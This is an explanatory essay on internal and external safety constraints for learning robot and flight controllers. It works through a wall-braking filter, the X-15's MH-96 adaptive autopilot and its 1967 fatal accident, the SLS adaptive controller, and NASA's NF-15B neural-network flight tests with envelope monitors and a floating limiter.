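# Internal and external constraints on learning robot controllers: safety guarantees and lost functionality

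## What internal and external constraints are

A robot controller is a program that turns sensor measurements of the robot and its surroundings into commands for its actuators, such as motors, brakes, or the control surfaces of an aircraft. After the actuators carry out a command, the sensors measure the result and the controller computes the next command. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) uses the example of an oven with a temperature sensor, a heater, and a rule that sets the heater's power. Safety for the oven is defined by an inequality, such as the temperature always staying below 400 °F, which divides all possible temperatures into safe and unsafe ones.

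An engineer can write the oven's rule by hand and prove from Newton's law of cooling where the temperature will settle. Nobody knows how to write an equally good rule for a robot hand that must turn an unfamiliar object, so engineers train one instead. A *learned controller*, or *policy*, is a rule produced by training, usually a neural network. It is written u = π_θ(x), where x is the robot's state (such as its position and speed), u is the command, and θ is the network's adjustable weights. Reinforcement learning, a common training method, changes θ by trial and error to maximize the numerical reward the policy collects.

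A robot can stop learning before it is deployed or continue learning during operation. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff et al., 2021), a review of both control theory and reinforcement learning, defines learning as offline when data from each trial update the model between trials, and as online when data adjust the parameters during operation. A robot can also react without learning, as *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026) points out, because a new observation can change its next action while every parameter stays the same. Online learning matters for safety because it changes the controller after testing has ended.

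### The replacement test

A safety constraint on a learning robot controller can be internal or external. An *internal constraint* acts through the controller's own learning rule, training objective, weights or structure. An *external constraint* limits the behaviour of the whole robot and stays in force whichever controller is installed. The survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015) made a similar distinction for artificial general intelligence, separating external constraints on its behaviour from designs that would be safe because of their internal make-up.

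To tell an internal constraint from an external one, we can replace the controller, leave the sensors, brakes and limiting mechanism unchanged, and check whether the constraint still holds. An external constraint must hold even with the worst controller imaginable, such as a program that commands full speed towards the nearest wall at every step.

Internal constraints are part of the controller, so replacing the controller removes them. The most familiar is a reward penalty for each collision during training, which leads the policy towards behaviour that collides less. Another is an adaptation law, the formula by which an adaptive controller retunes itself during operation. In model reference adaptive control, this law adjusts the controller's parameters so that the robot behaves like a stable reference model. A third kind is built into the network's structure or weights. For example, engineers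 can limit how sharply the output reacts to the input by requiring ‖π(x₁) − π(x₂)‖ ≤ ρ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for every pair of states. For some kinds of robot dynamics, a small enough ρ yields a proof that the motion stays stable.

A governor that caps wheel speed still works when the controller is replaced, and so does a limiter that clips torque commands at a fixed value. The same is true of a *safety filter*, a runtime component that passes the controller's command if it is safe and otherwise changes or replaces it. Writers on filters state the replacement test in almost the same words. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes the aim as safety "for any autonomous task policy". *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) proves a theorem about a class of formally written task rules that holds for any task policy, and the proof does not use the policy's internals.

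Brunke and colleagues describe a "safety layer" that moves a neural-network policy's command to the nearest safe one. This layer is an internal constraint if it is part of the software that gets replaced, and an external one if it sits downstream and stays in place. A filter used only during training is a mixed case. It bounds any policy while it is in place, but once engineers remove it, only what the policy has learned from it remains, and that is an internal constraint.

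### Failure set, safe set and backup controller

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on how to prove robots safe, starts from a constraint set C, the states that the designer allows. Its complement is the *failure set* F, the states that must never occur, such as contact with a wall. Checking that the robot is outside F now is not enough because, as Gao and colleagues explain, a robot can be within its position limit but already moving too fast to stop before crossing it.

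The remedy is a smaller set. A *safe set* S is a set of states that lies wholly inside C and has one further property:

for every x in S, some available sequence of commands keeps the robot in S from then on.

From any state in S, the robot has some way to stay safe, but the learned controller may not take it. Wang and colleagues also define the largest such set, the maximal safe set. From any state outside it, no command can keep the robot out of F.

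A *backup controller*, π_b, supplies the saving commands. It is simple and trusted, and it takes over when the filter overrules the learned controller. The idea comes from the Simplex architecture, which, as *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) recounts, pairs a high-performance controller with a verified baseline that takes control when safety conditions come under threat. Wang and colleagues break a filter down into a backup controller, a monitor that judges each proposed command, and a rule for intervening. In the simplest version:

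applied command = π_θ(x) if the monitor finds that the robot will stay in S; otherwise π_b(x).

Each change the filter makes to a command is an *intervention*. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) distinguishes filters that replace an unsafe command from filters that project it, meaning they shift it to a nearby safe one. Brunke and colleagues write projection as a small optimisation problem: minimise ‖u − u_learned‖² over all commands u that keep the next state in S for every disturbance within stated bounds. Replacement restricts the learned controller least in principle, according to Wang and colleagues, but it can make the robot jerk back and forth when the controller keeps pushing it towards the edge of S. Projection gives smoother motion but requires solving the optimisation problem at every step.

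### Three levels of safety

The word "safe" is used for claims of very different strength. Brunke and colleagues sort them into three levels, using a function c that is zero or negative when the robot respects the constraint. For a robot near a wall, c could be the negative of its distance to the wall.

- Level III, satisfied always: c(x_k, u_k, w_k) ≤ 0 at every time step k, where w_k is the disturbance at that step.
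- Level II, satisfied with a stated probability: Pr(c(x_k, u_k, w_k) ≤ 0) ≥ p at every step.
- Level I, encouraged: the designer tolerates an excess, c ≤ ε, and charges a penalty that grows with ε, or else limits only the expected total of c over a run.

Level II is weaker than it looks because the formula bounds each step separately. A moving robot's steps are not independent, but if they were, then with p = 0.999 and ten steps a second, the chance of at least one violation within a minute would be 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%. The expected-total form of Level I has a different weakness. Gao and colleagues stress that a policy can meet a budget for expected cost and still fail on an individual run.

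Internal and external constraints can each reach different levels. A reward penalty is internal and reaches Level I. Some adaptive controllers are also internal, but they have stability proofs that Brunke and colleagues place at Level III, though the proofs depend on assumptions about how the unknown part of the dynamics enters the equations. An external filter with a valid safe set reaches Level II or III, while one that relies on a learned estimate of danger, without a model of the robot, reaches only Level I. Designers also combine levels in one robot, with hard limits on commands and soft limits on states.

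Only a proof that covers every case within stated assumptions should be called a *guarantee*. A low failure rate in tests is a different kind of evidence.

### A robot driving at a wall

The smallest useful safety filter fits in one line. A robot drives straight at a wall at speed v, with distance d left. A command to brake takes 0.1 s to act, and in that time the robot covers 0.1v. It then slows at a rate a and needs a further v²/(2a) to stop. The robot may therefore go at speed v only if

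0.1v + v²/(2a) ≤ d.

The failure set is d < 0, which means the robot has driven into the wall. The safe set is every combination of d and v that satisfies the inequality, and the backup controller is full braking. Before passing a command on, the filter predicts the position and speed the robot would have at the next check and tests whether they are in the safe set. If they aren't, a replacing filter brakes fully, whereas a projecting filter reduces the speed to the highest permitted value.

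At 1.5 m from the wall, the speed limit depends on the braking deceleration, a, that the engineers can guarantee. If a is 2 m/s², the limit is 2.26 m/s. If they can guarantee only 1 m/s², because the floor may be dusty or the load heavy, the limit is 1.63 m/s, 28% lower. This percentage hardly changes with distance. The two limits are 1.23 and 0.90 m/s at 0.5 m, and 4.28 and 3.06 m/s at 5 m.

If the floor is good and the brakes deliver 2 m/s², the cautious robot, braking from 1.63 m/s, stops with 67 cm to spare and could safely have driven faster. This is *conservatism*, which means forbidding safe behaviour because of margins or a crude model. The opposite mistake is worse. A robot whose filter assumes 2 m/s² on a floor that allows only 1 m/s² can approach at 2.26 m/s and hit the wall at about 1.6 m/s, even though it satisfied the inequality until the moment it should have started braking.

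The guarantee therefore holds only if the distance reading is right, the wall stands still, the delay never exceeds 0.1 s, the robot does not speed up during the delay, and the brakes deliver at least a. None of these assumptions concerns the learned controller. Methods reviewed by Brunke and colleagues can recover some of the lost speed by using data from the robot to narrow the range of conditions a design must allow for. The monitor can also add conservatism. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), an imperfect detector of unfamiliar inputs sometimes triggered the fallback when no violation would have followed. That design had no way to return to normal operation, so a false alarm prevented the robot from finishing its task.

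The inequality takes only three multiplications, an addition and a comparison, and predicting the next position and speed takes a few more operations. Slow computing would still lower the speed limit, because it lengthens the delay. Increasing the delay from 0.1 s to 0.2 s reduces the limit with good brakes from 2.26 to 2.08 m/s.

On the same task, a network that learned to brake from penalties on the good floor may well approach at 2 m/s or more and stop neatly. That is faster than the cautious filter would allow, and the only computation needed is running the network. But its weights contain no inequality that an engineer could check, and no value of a to lower when the floor gets wet. A heavier penalty would probably make the network more cautious without producing a proof. Engineers therefore have to rely on testing, which takes many trials to provide strong evidence. By the calculation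 that Gao and colleagues give, 50 independent trials without a failure still leave a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate, and only for conditions like those of the trials. If the engineers later retrain the network for another task, they have to test its braking again, whereas they can keep the filter unchanged.

Engineers can run the trained network's commands through the filter, and many do. The network then provides the skill while the filter enforces the bound, and the filter will seldom intervene if the network already brakes well.

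Two numbers, distance and speed, describe this robot completely, so one line is enough. An arm with seven joints needs fourteen numbers, a position and a speed for each joint. Gao and colleagues note that the computation needed to find a safe set on a grid of states grows exponentially with that count. Three questions therefore need new answers for each real machine: what the constraint guarantees and under what assumptions, what the robot can no longer do, and how much computation the robot must do on board while moving to enforce the constraint.

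## The X-15's self-adjusting autopilot

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and it then flew freely for around twelve minutes. It could reach six times the speed of sound and climb above 350,000 feet, where the air is too thin for control surfaces to work. On the way down, the surfaces became fully effective again within a minute or two.

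Two of the three X-15s had autopilots with fixed gain settings that the pilot could select. (A *gain* is the factor by which a controller multiplies an error to obtain a command.) The third, X-15-3, carried the Minneapolis-Honeywell MH-96 autopilot, which changed its own gains in flight. It learned only one gain for each axis of rotation, but it adjusted these gains continuously, which makes it an early case of online learning.

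### A gain held at the edge of oscillation

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the MH-96 worked. When the pilot moved the stick, a reference model turned the movement into a desired rate of rotation, using a simple formula for the response pilots would like. Gyroscopes measured the actual rate. The autopilot multiplied the difference by its gain and moved the tail surfaces to bring the two rates closer together.

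A higher gain makes the aircraft follow the reference model more closely, up to a point. Because the surfaces respond with a delay, very strong corrections arrive late and overshoot, and the aircraft starts to oscillate. The gain at which this begins is the critical gain, and it changes with speed and altitude. A conventional autopilot needs a table of gains for different flight conditions, prepared from the aircraft's aerodynamics. The MH-96 found the critical gain by trial. It raised the gain until a small oscillation appeared in its own commands, and lowered the gain when the oscillation grew past a preset size. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, write the signal that drove these changes as

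y = |G_f δ| − k_set,

where δ is the autopilot's command, G_f is a filter that passes only the frequencies at which instability first shows, and k_set is the tolerated amplitude. A positive y lowered the gain and a negative y raised it. Nothing in the formula describes the aircraft.

This made the autopilot quicker to design, since engineers did not need accurate aerodynamic data, and it tolerated changes to the airframe. Technicians once coated one side of the horizontal tail with half an inch of experimental heat shielding, and the handling did not change. In a simulator, NASA altered the aircraft's basic stability until no pilot could fly it unaided, and the MH-96 still gave acceptable handling. Pilots rated the adaptive and fixed-gain aircraft about equally in most phases of flight. The MH-96 was clearly better outside the atmosphere and during re-entry, where its higher gain damped out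 oscillations before the air thickened.

NASA also recorded weaknesses in the rule. The gain was usually not at its critical value. Sharp stick movements, turbulence and electrical noise all resembled the oscillation the filter was meant to detect, so they drove the gain down when the pilot needed it. During re-entry, the gain stayed at the maximum it had reached in thin air, even after the critical value had fallen far below it, because slack in the mechanical linkages hid the first small oscillations.

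The worst trouble came when the actuators reached their limits. The tail surfaces could move at no more than 26 degrees per second, so a surface swinging back and forth once a second could move only about 4 degrees either side of centre. If the autopilot commanded a larger swing, the surface lagged behind the command, and the added delay reinforced the oscillation. A large, slow command could also drive the electronics to their maximum signal, which flattened the fast ripple that the filter measured. The autopilot then detected no oscillation and raised the gain further. This produced a *limit cycle*, an oscillation that sustains itself at a constant size. Because the same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, saturation in pitch could leave no movement available for roll control. On two flights before the accident, the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll for this reason.

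The rule that cut the gain was an internal constraint because it was part of the adaptation itself. It had been tested, but nobody had proved that the loop of aircraft, actuators and gain changer would remain stable, even under ideal conditions.

### Flight 3-65

On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams took X-15-3 on its 65th flight, with a plan to reach about 250,000 feet and run several experiments. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the timeline:

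| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The B-52 releases the X-15. |
| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe begins arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system. |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument malfunction lights. |
| 10:31:40 | He starts a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre and exceeds the specified bank angles. The nose begins to drift slowly to the right. |
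| 10:32:51 | The aircraft passes its peak at about 261,000 feet. |
| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to direct manual control of the small rocket thrusters. |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends. |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin. |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an inverted dive. |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle and drives the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. |
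| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up. |

The accelerations incapacitated Adams, and he died in the break-up or on impact, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014). When NASA reopened the case, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) described the crash as the only fatal aerospace accident involving a crewed vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

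Control engineers usually describe the accident as a failure of adaptive control. *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007) identifies it as the event that showed early adaptive controllers had no guarantee of stability. NASA's later analyses begin with events more than three minutes before the limit cycle. Barshi and colleagues trace the accident to managers who did not require environmental testing of the probe before it was installed on the aircraft. They also blame the system design and the ground controllers for failing to warn Adams that his controls and instruments might be unreliable. Ground control told him he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported the spin. His main attitude instrument had two modes, and his inputs suggest that he mistook one for the other. Barshi and colleagues judge that the flight would very likely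 have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction.

In the later analyses, the MH-96 still contributed to the crash. Barshi and colleagues attribute the aircraft's destruction to structural loads from the limit cycle. They think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he took manual control, as procedure required. The 1971 NASA account differs slightly on the mechanism: saturation removed damping and control, so the motions left over from the spin continued until they overloaded the structure.

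The adaptive rule probably also did harm earlier in the flight. The MH-96 used its gain to determine when to fire the thrusters, and electrical noise lowered the gain. This would explain why the thrusters worked only intermittently during the disturbance, when, according to Barshi and colleagues, Adams had no reliable control. The electrical fault started the accident, and the gain rule appears to have turned it into a control problem twice, first by lowering the gain and then by letting it run too high. A proof of stability might have prevented the second problem but would not have addressed the untested probe or the confusing display.

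### Deriving the learning rule from a proof

After 1970, researchers in adaptive control began to choose learning rules that would guarantee stability. Their main tool was the *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is zero when a system is in its desired state, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves. The energy of a ball rolling with friction in a bowl is an example. Once engineers have found such a function, they know, without calculating any particular motion, that the system cannot run away from the desired state.

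A simplified aircraft that can only roll shows how a learning rule comes out of this. Let p be its roll rate and u the command, and suppose that

ṗ = a p + u,

where the dot means rate of change and a is a fixed number that nobody knows. The reference model is ṗ_m = −m p_m + m r, where r is the pilot's command and m is a positive number that the designer picks. If the designer knew a, the command u = −(a + m)p + m r would make the aircraft match the model exactly. Since a is unknown, the controller uses an adjustable gain θ in place of a + m. Let e = p − p_m be the tracking error and θ̃ = θ − (a + m) the error in the gain. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

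ė = −m e − θ̃ p.

Now take V = ½e² + θ̃²/(2γ), which is zero only when both errors are zero. The positive number γ sets the speed of learning. The rate of change of V is

V̇ = −m e² + θ̃ (θ̇/γ − p e).

The first term is never positive. The second could have either sign because θ̃ is unknown, but the designer can choose θ̇. Setting θ̇ = γ p e makes the bracket zero and leaves V̇ = −m e². V therefore never grows, so both errors stay bounded. If the pilot's commands are bounded, a short further argument shows that the tracking error shrinks to zero. The rule uses only quantities that the aircraft can measure, and the proof holds even if the gain θ never reaches its ideal value a + m.

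This argument fails when the actuator saturates, unless the designer accounts for saturation. When u exceeds what the actuator can deliver, the aircraft falls behind the model even if θ is perfect, and the rule would wrongly keep changing θ. The designer can correct for this by calculating how much of the error comes from the actuator limit. Let Δu be the difference between the delivered and the requested command. A second equation, ė_Δ = −m e_Δ + Δu, tracks the error that this shortfall causes. The remaining error, e_u = e − e_Δ, obeys the original error equation, so the controller learns only from e_u and the proof for V still holds. But the proof now bounds e_u, not the aircraft's motion. If a is positive and the aircraft is already rolling so fast that a p exceeds the largest possible command, it will roll faster whatever the controller does.

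Dydek and colleagues applied this approach to a full model of the X-15 and returned to it in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010). Their controller has a conventional part, with gains for ten flight conditions along the planned path, and an adaptive part that adds corrections. An extra term in the learning rule pulls the adjustable parameters back whenever their overall size passes a fixed limit.

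In the simulation, the electrical fault was an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface, starting 80 seconds into the flight. With a reconstruction of the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted in heading, left its planned path near the peak, spun and crashed. With the new controller, it completed the flight almost as well as it did without the fault, although its control surfaces were at or near their limits for long periods.

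Dydek and colleagues conclude from this that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller. That conclusion goes well beyond their evidence, which is one simulated flight path with one fault. The simulated loss was permanent, whereas the real disturbance was temporary and ended 44 seconds before the limit cycle began. Adams also recovered from the spin, but the simulated aircraft with the MH-96 never did.

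The proof depends on several assumptions about the aircraft:

- Linear equations describe its motion well enough close to the planned path. A spin is far outside that region.
- A damaged surface may lose effectiveness, but it still pushes in the right direction.
- The designer knows how far each surface can move. The saturation term covers limits on position, whereas the surfaces on Flight 3-65 were moving at their limit on speed.
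- The controller has correct measurements of the aircraft's angles to the airflow. NASA's 1971 account describes the X-15's readings of these angles as unreliable at high altitude.

Under these assumptions, the redesign is an internal constraint with a guarantee, but it restricts learning. The proof determines the direction of every parameter change and limits the parameters' size, so engineers cannot switch to a different learning rule just because it performs better in tests. The extra computation is small, since each update consists of multiplications and additions on a short list of measurements.

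### The Space Launch System's adaptive controller

NASA's Space Launch System, a heavy rocket for crewed missions, has an adaptive controller that borrows from the X-15 design, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*. *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) describes how it takes the gains of a conventional controller, which engineers scheduled in advance, and multiplies them by a number k, normally 1. k rises if the rocket responds more sluggishly than a reference model, and falls if high-frequency oscillation appears in the commands, as it did in the MH-96. A third term steadily draws k back towards 1.

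In the version that VanZwieten and colleagues describe, k must stay between 0.5 and 2. These limits move with the rocket's scheduled gains, whereas the MH-96 had a single maximum gain, which was high enough for the edge of space but far too high for denser air. The rocket's limits also match a standard design rule that a launch vehicle must remain stable if its gain is halved or doubled. That rule assumes a constant change, so NASA's engineers also calculated how much a continuously varying k could disturb the rocket without making it unstable. The calculation assumes that the rocket behaves as modelled, but it does not use the rule that sets k, so the limits act as an external constraint on the adaptive part.

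The Lyapunov proof for this controller covers only a modified version of the terms that raise k and return it to 1. It leaves out the term that lowers k in response to oscillation, which is the part closest to the MH-96. For the rest, NASA relied on simulation. The adaptive part increased the range of gain errors that the rocket could survive by about 5 decibels on average, a factor of nearly 1.8, and slightly reduced its tolerance of delay. It made little difference in ordinary simulated flights, as its designers intended, but helped in many of the 48 extreme cases that engineers devised, such as badly mispredicted bending of the rocket's structure. It could not fully correct a fault that required three times the scheduled gain, because k stops at 2.

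## The F-15 whose neural network learned in flight

In 2006 NASA test pilots flew a modified F-15, the NF-15B, while three small neural networks changed their weights in the air. The goal of the Intelligent Flight Control System project was an aircraft that a pilot could still control after damage, without relying on a table of gains for each kind of damage or first identifying what had broken. After a simulated failure, the networks were meant to improve the aircraft's handling by one level on the scale that test pilots use, according to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues.

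The NF-15B has ailerons, rudders, canards (small movable surfaces ahead of the wings) and stabilators (movable horizontal tail surfaces). The stabilators provide most of the control in pitch and roll. No mechanical linkage connects the stick to any surface, so every command goes through the flight computers.

### A fixed controller and a learned correction

As on the X-15, a reference model turns the pilot's stick movement into a desired motion. A fixed controller then calculates which surface positions should produce it, by a method called *dynamic inversion*. The controller contains a simplified model of the aircraft, ẋ = Ax + Bu, where x is the aircraft's motion and u the positions of the surfaces, and solves it for

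u = B⁻¹(ẋ_c − Ax),

where ẋ_c is the desired acceleration. Ordinary feedback corrects small errors in A and B. A jammed stabilator makes B badly wrong. Pulling the stick then produces about half the expected pitching moment and a strong roll.

The networks were there to correct such large errors. Each one adds a correction U_ad = WᵀB_a to the commanded acceleration about one axis. B_a is a list of inputs, such as tracking errors and the commands for the other axes, and W is the list of weights: seven for pitch, six for roll and ten for yaw. Eighty times a second, the software updates the weights by the rule

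Ẇ = −G(U_err B_a + L|U_err|W),

where U_err is the feedback controller's correction for the tracking error, and G and L are constants. The first term works much like the rule θ̇ = γpe in the roll example above, and the second pulls the weights back towards zero. According to Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, a Lyapunov proof bounds the tracking error and the weights.

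The engineers added two more internal constraints. They capped the size of each weight, and they gave the learning rule a *dead zone*, so that it ignores errors below a threshold. They flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator, without simulating a failure, and set the threshold at 120% of the errors they saw.

The fixed controller ran in the aircraft's main flight computers, which had four redundant channels. Each channel also held the conventional control laws, on separate processors. The networks ran on a single added research computer with three 400 MHz boards, each with 256 MB of memory. Two boards ran research software and the third handled communication. Using only one research computer kept the hardware simple, but its faults could not be detected by comparing it with a second copy.

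The Lyapunov proof does not cover a broken computer or a programming error. The engineers' worst case was a *hardover*, a false command that quickly drives a control surface to an extreme position and holds it there. They therefore programmed external constraints into the main flight computers and used the conventional control laws as the backup controller.

### Limits on the aircraft's motion

Before a test, the pilot chose the limits, the simulated failure and the network settings from three cockpit menus called Pick-a-Limit, Dial-a-Gain and Choose-a-Test. The menus allowed about 450 combinations, and the project tested only a small subset of them. Engaging a test could take 14 switch and button presses, and the control room cleared and checked each selection. Engineers could also change gains, dead zones and weight limits between flights by replacing a configuration file, without recompiling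 the software.

Pick-a-Limit offered two envelopes, and the flight computers reverted to the conventional control laws as soon as any measurement went outside the chosen one. Both allowed angles of attack from −4 to 12 degrees, sideslip up to 5 degrees either way, Mach numbers from 0.55 to 0.95 and altitudes from 15,000 to 35,000 feet. The narrow envelope limited the roll rate to 75 degrees per second, the pitch rate to 45 degrees per second and sideways acceleration to 0.5 g. The wide one raised these limits to 300 degrees per second, 60 degrees per second and 1 g.

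These limits did not stop a hardover in time. In a simulated pitch-up hardover, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the sideways acceleration became unacceptable without reaching the limit, so the monitor never acted. The project's pilot had asked that no disengagement add more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways to steady flight. As with the robot driving at a wall, checking the present state was not enough, and the engineers needed to limit the command itself before the aircraft responded to it.

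### The floating limiter

The *floating limiter* surrounds the network's command with a window that moves slowly. The command can change at any speed within the window, but a large correction can build up only as fast as the window moves. A fixed cap on the command would have been simpler, but a jammed stabilator requires a large, lasting correction just to keep the aircraft level, and a cap high enough to permit that would also permit a sudden false command of the same size.

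Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, give the rule for the upper bound at step n as

UB(n) = min{ s(n) + Δ, UB(n−1) + R·δt },

where s is the network's command, Δ is the distance it may move at any speed, R is the drift rate and δt is the time between steps. The lower bound mirrors this. A command that reaches a bound triggers three actions:

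- The limiter holds the command at the bound, which continues to drift.
- It signals the network to stop learning.
- It starts a timer. If the command is still at the bound when the time runs out, the conventional laws take over. If the command moves away first, the timer resets.

Fixed outer limits also apply, and crossing one disengages the network. They catch a command that grows too slowly to touch the moving bounds.

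Larson and colleagues list the settings for an improved version of the controller. The drift rates after a failure in this table are those for a stabilator jammed at its *trim* position, the position it holds in steady flight:

| Setting | Roll | Pitch | Yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window Δ (deg/s²) | 200 | 52 | 0.10 |
| Drift rate before a failure (deg/s³) | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Drift rate for 3 s after the failure (deg/s³) | 150 | 50 | 0.03 |
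| Drift rate from then on (deg/s³) | 500 | 90 | 0.01 |
| Outer limit (deg/s²) | 775 | 300 | 0.2 |
| Time allowed at a bound (s) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

If a fault on the healthy aircraft made the pitch command jump from 0 to 250 deg/s², the limiter would pass about 52 deg/s², and the conventional laws would take over a tenth of a second later. A steadily growing command could reach the outer limit of 300 deg/s² without touching a bound. This would take five minutes at a drift rate of 1 deg/s³, but only 3.3 seconds at the later rate of 90 deg/s³. The faster drift rate helps the network correct a jam, but it also lets a faulty command grow faster.

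In simulation, the limiter held the pitch-up hardover to about 2.3 g. With a destabilised aircraft, a hardover reached 11 g without the limiter and loaded the forward fuselage to more than twice its *design limit load*, the largest load engineers expect a structure to carry in service. With the limiter, the peak was about 2.5 g. Larson and colleagues repeated each manoeuvre with the hardover inserted half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. The limiter guarantees a bound on the network's command, but the evidence that this bound also protects the structure comes from simulation rather than a proof.

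Napolitano's team first considered monitoring 36 signals, including the sum of each network's weights, but settled on six: the tracking error and the network's output for each axis. The smaller set was easier to validate and included nothing specific to the network's structure, but it gave somewhat less coverage. In one simulated failure, the sum of the weights revealed a problem that the network's output did not. Tighter settings could make up for slower detection, but they would also raise more false alarms.

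### Flights with a jammed stabilator

To simulate a failure in the flight tests, the computers locked the left stabilator at its trim position, or 2 or 4 degrees from it. At 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75, two pilots flew close formation with another aircraft and aimed a gunsight at a target in a 3 g turn. They flew both tasks with no failure, with the failure alone, and with the failure and the networks on. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10. Ratings of 1 to 3 are Level 1, 4 to 6 are Level 2, and 7 to 9 are Level 3.

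Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, found no consistent improvement in formation flight. The pilots gave these ratings for holding position precisely:

| Stabilator position | Pilot A, networks off | Pilot A, networks on | Pilot B, networks off | Pilot B, networks on (pitch / roll) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At trim | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 / 7 |
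| 2° from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 / 7 |
| 4° from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 / 4 |

The networks helped in some tests. When pilot A flew with the stabilator 2 degrees from trim, they cut the unwanted roll from a pitch command by about 30% near the aircraft's natural frequency, and he found the aircraft less sluggish. In the gunsight task with the stabilator jammed at trim, his rating for bringing the sight onto the target improved from 5 to 3 with the networks on.

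Pilot B gave two ratings of 7 for a *pilot-induced oscillation*, in which a pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and keep it swinging. He had not reported this rolling oscillation with the networks off. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced it in the 2-degree case to one weight in the pitch network, which had grown to 0.33. This weight reduced the unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled, but it also distorted the roll response. In their linear model of the aircraft, a roll weight of −0.5 instead of −0.15 removed the distortion. Even during the oscillation, though, the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, a constraint meant to prevent needless learning, so the learning rule never made that change.

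Pilot B also did worse in the gunsight task with the networks on. With the stabilator 2 degrees from trim, his ratings for precise aiming worsened from 2.5 to 6 in pitch and from 3 to 6 in roll. Bomben and colleagues conclude that the networks made the aircraft much more prone to oscillation in pitch when a stabilator was jammed.

Two pilots are a small sample, and they were adapting as well as the networks. On his first flight with the stabilator jammed at trim and the networks off, pilot A gave ratings of 6 and 5 for the formation task. On a later flight with the same failure, his ratings improved to 3 and 3. He had learned to push the stick diagonally, apparently without noticing, which left less for the networks to improve.

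### Flights with a destabilised pitch axis

The networks were more clearly successful with the second kind of simulated failure. The canards normally move with the angle of attack to help keep the aircraft stable. To simulate the failure, the engineers changed the multiplier on this response from 1, its value on the healthy aircraft, to a negative number, so that the canards made the aircraft less stable.

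Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, measured how much stability was left. The gain margin in this table is the drop in pitch-control gain that would make the aircraft unstable, in decibels, and the phase margin is the extra lag that would do so, in degrees:

| Canard multiplier | Gain margin, off | Gain margin, on | Phase margin, off | Phase margin, on |
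|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 47.3 | 47.1 |
| −1.0 | 3.1 | 6.5 | 41.3 | 47.3 |
| −1.25 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 27.6 | 41.3 |
| −1.5 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 17.4 | 46.3 |

At a multiplier of −1.5, the aircraft would have become unstable if it lost 18% of its gain with the networks off, or about 44% with them on. Pilots also flew at −1.75 with the networks off, where a loss of about 7% (0.6 decibels) would have made the aircraft unstable.

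These figures describe the aircraft after one fixed series of training manoeuvres. The weights were still changing when the pilot repeated the last manoeuvre at −1.5, a sweep of the stick through slow and then fast oscillations. The aircraft followed its reference model more closely, but the rising gain reduced the stability margin at high frequencies, where it could eventually have made the structure vibrate. The learning rule does not measure stability margin, so it would have responded only after oscillations had begun.

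### Room for large corrections

During the repeated sweep, one pitch weight reached its limit of −0.5. It had also reached that limit in the jammed-stabilator flights, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suggest that a wider limit might have allowed better pitch tracking there. In the sweep, however, a wider limit would have let the weight keep moving in a direction that was already reducing the margin, so no single value suits both cases.

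The floating limiter also interfered most when the failure was large. In simulations with pre-programmed stick movements, it sometimes disengaged the network during a manoeuvre or within a few time steps of the network being engaged, typically with the largest stabilator and canard failures. The problem went away when the engineers replayed stick movements recorded from a pilot, who had compensated for the aircraft's poor stability. In the 2006 flights, the limiter caused no needless disengagements in normal flying but a few in aggressive flying. NASA did not fly the same failure with both a tight and a loose limiter, so the flights don't show how much correction the limiter prevented.

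Safety limited the size of the failures that the flights could test. Bomben and colleagues ruled out larger stabilator failures because a sudden return to the conventional control laws would have jolted the aircraft too hard. The networks were meant for severe damage, but the flights tested them on failures that the fixed controller and a practised pilot could mostly handle.

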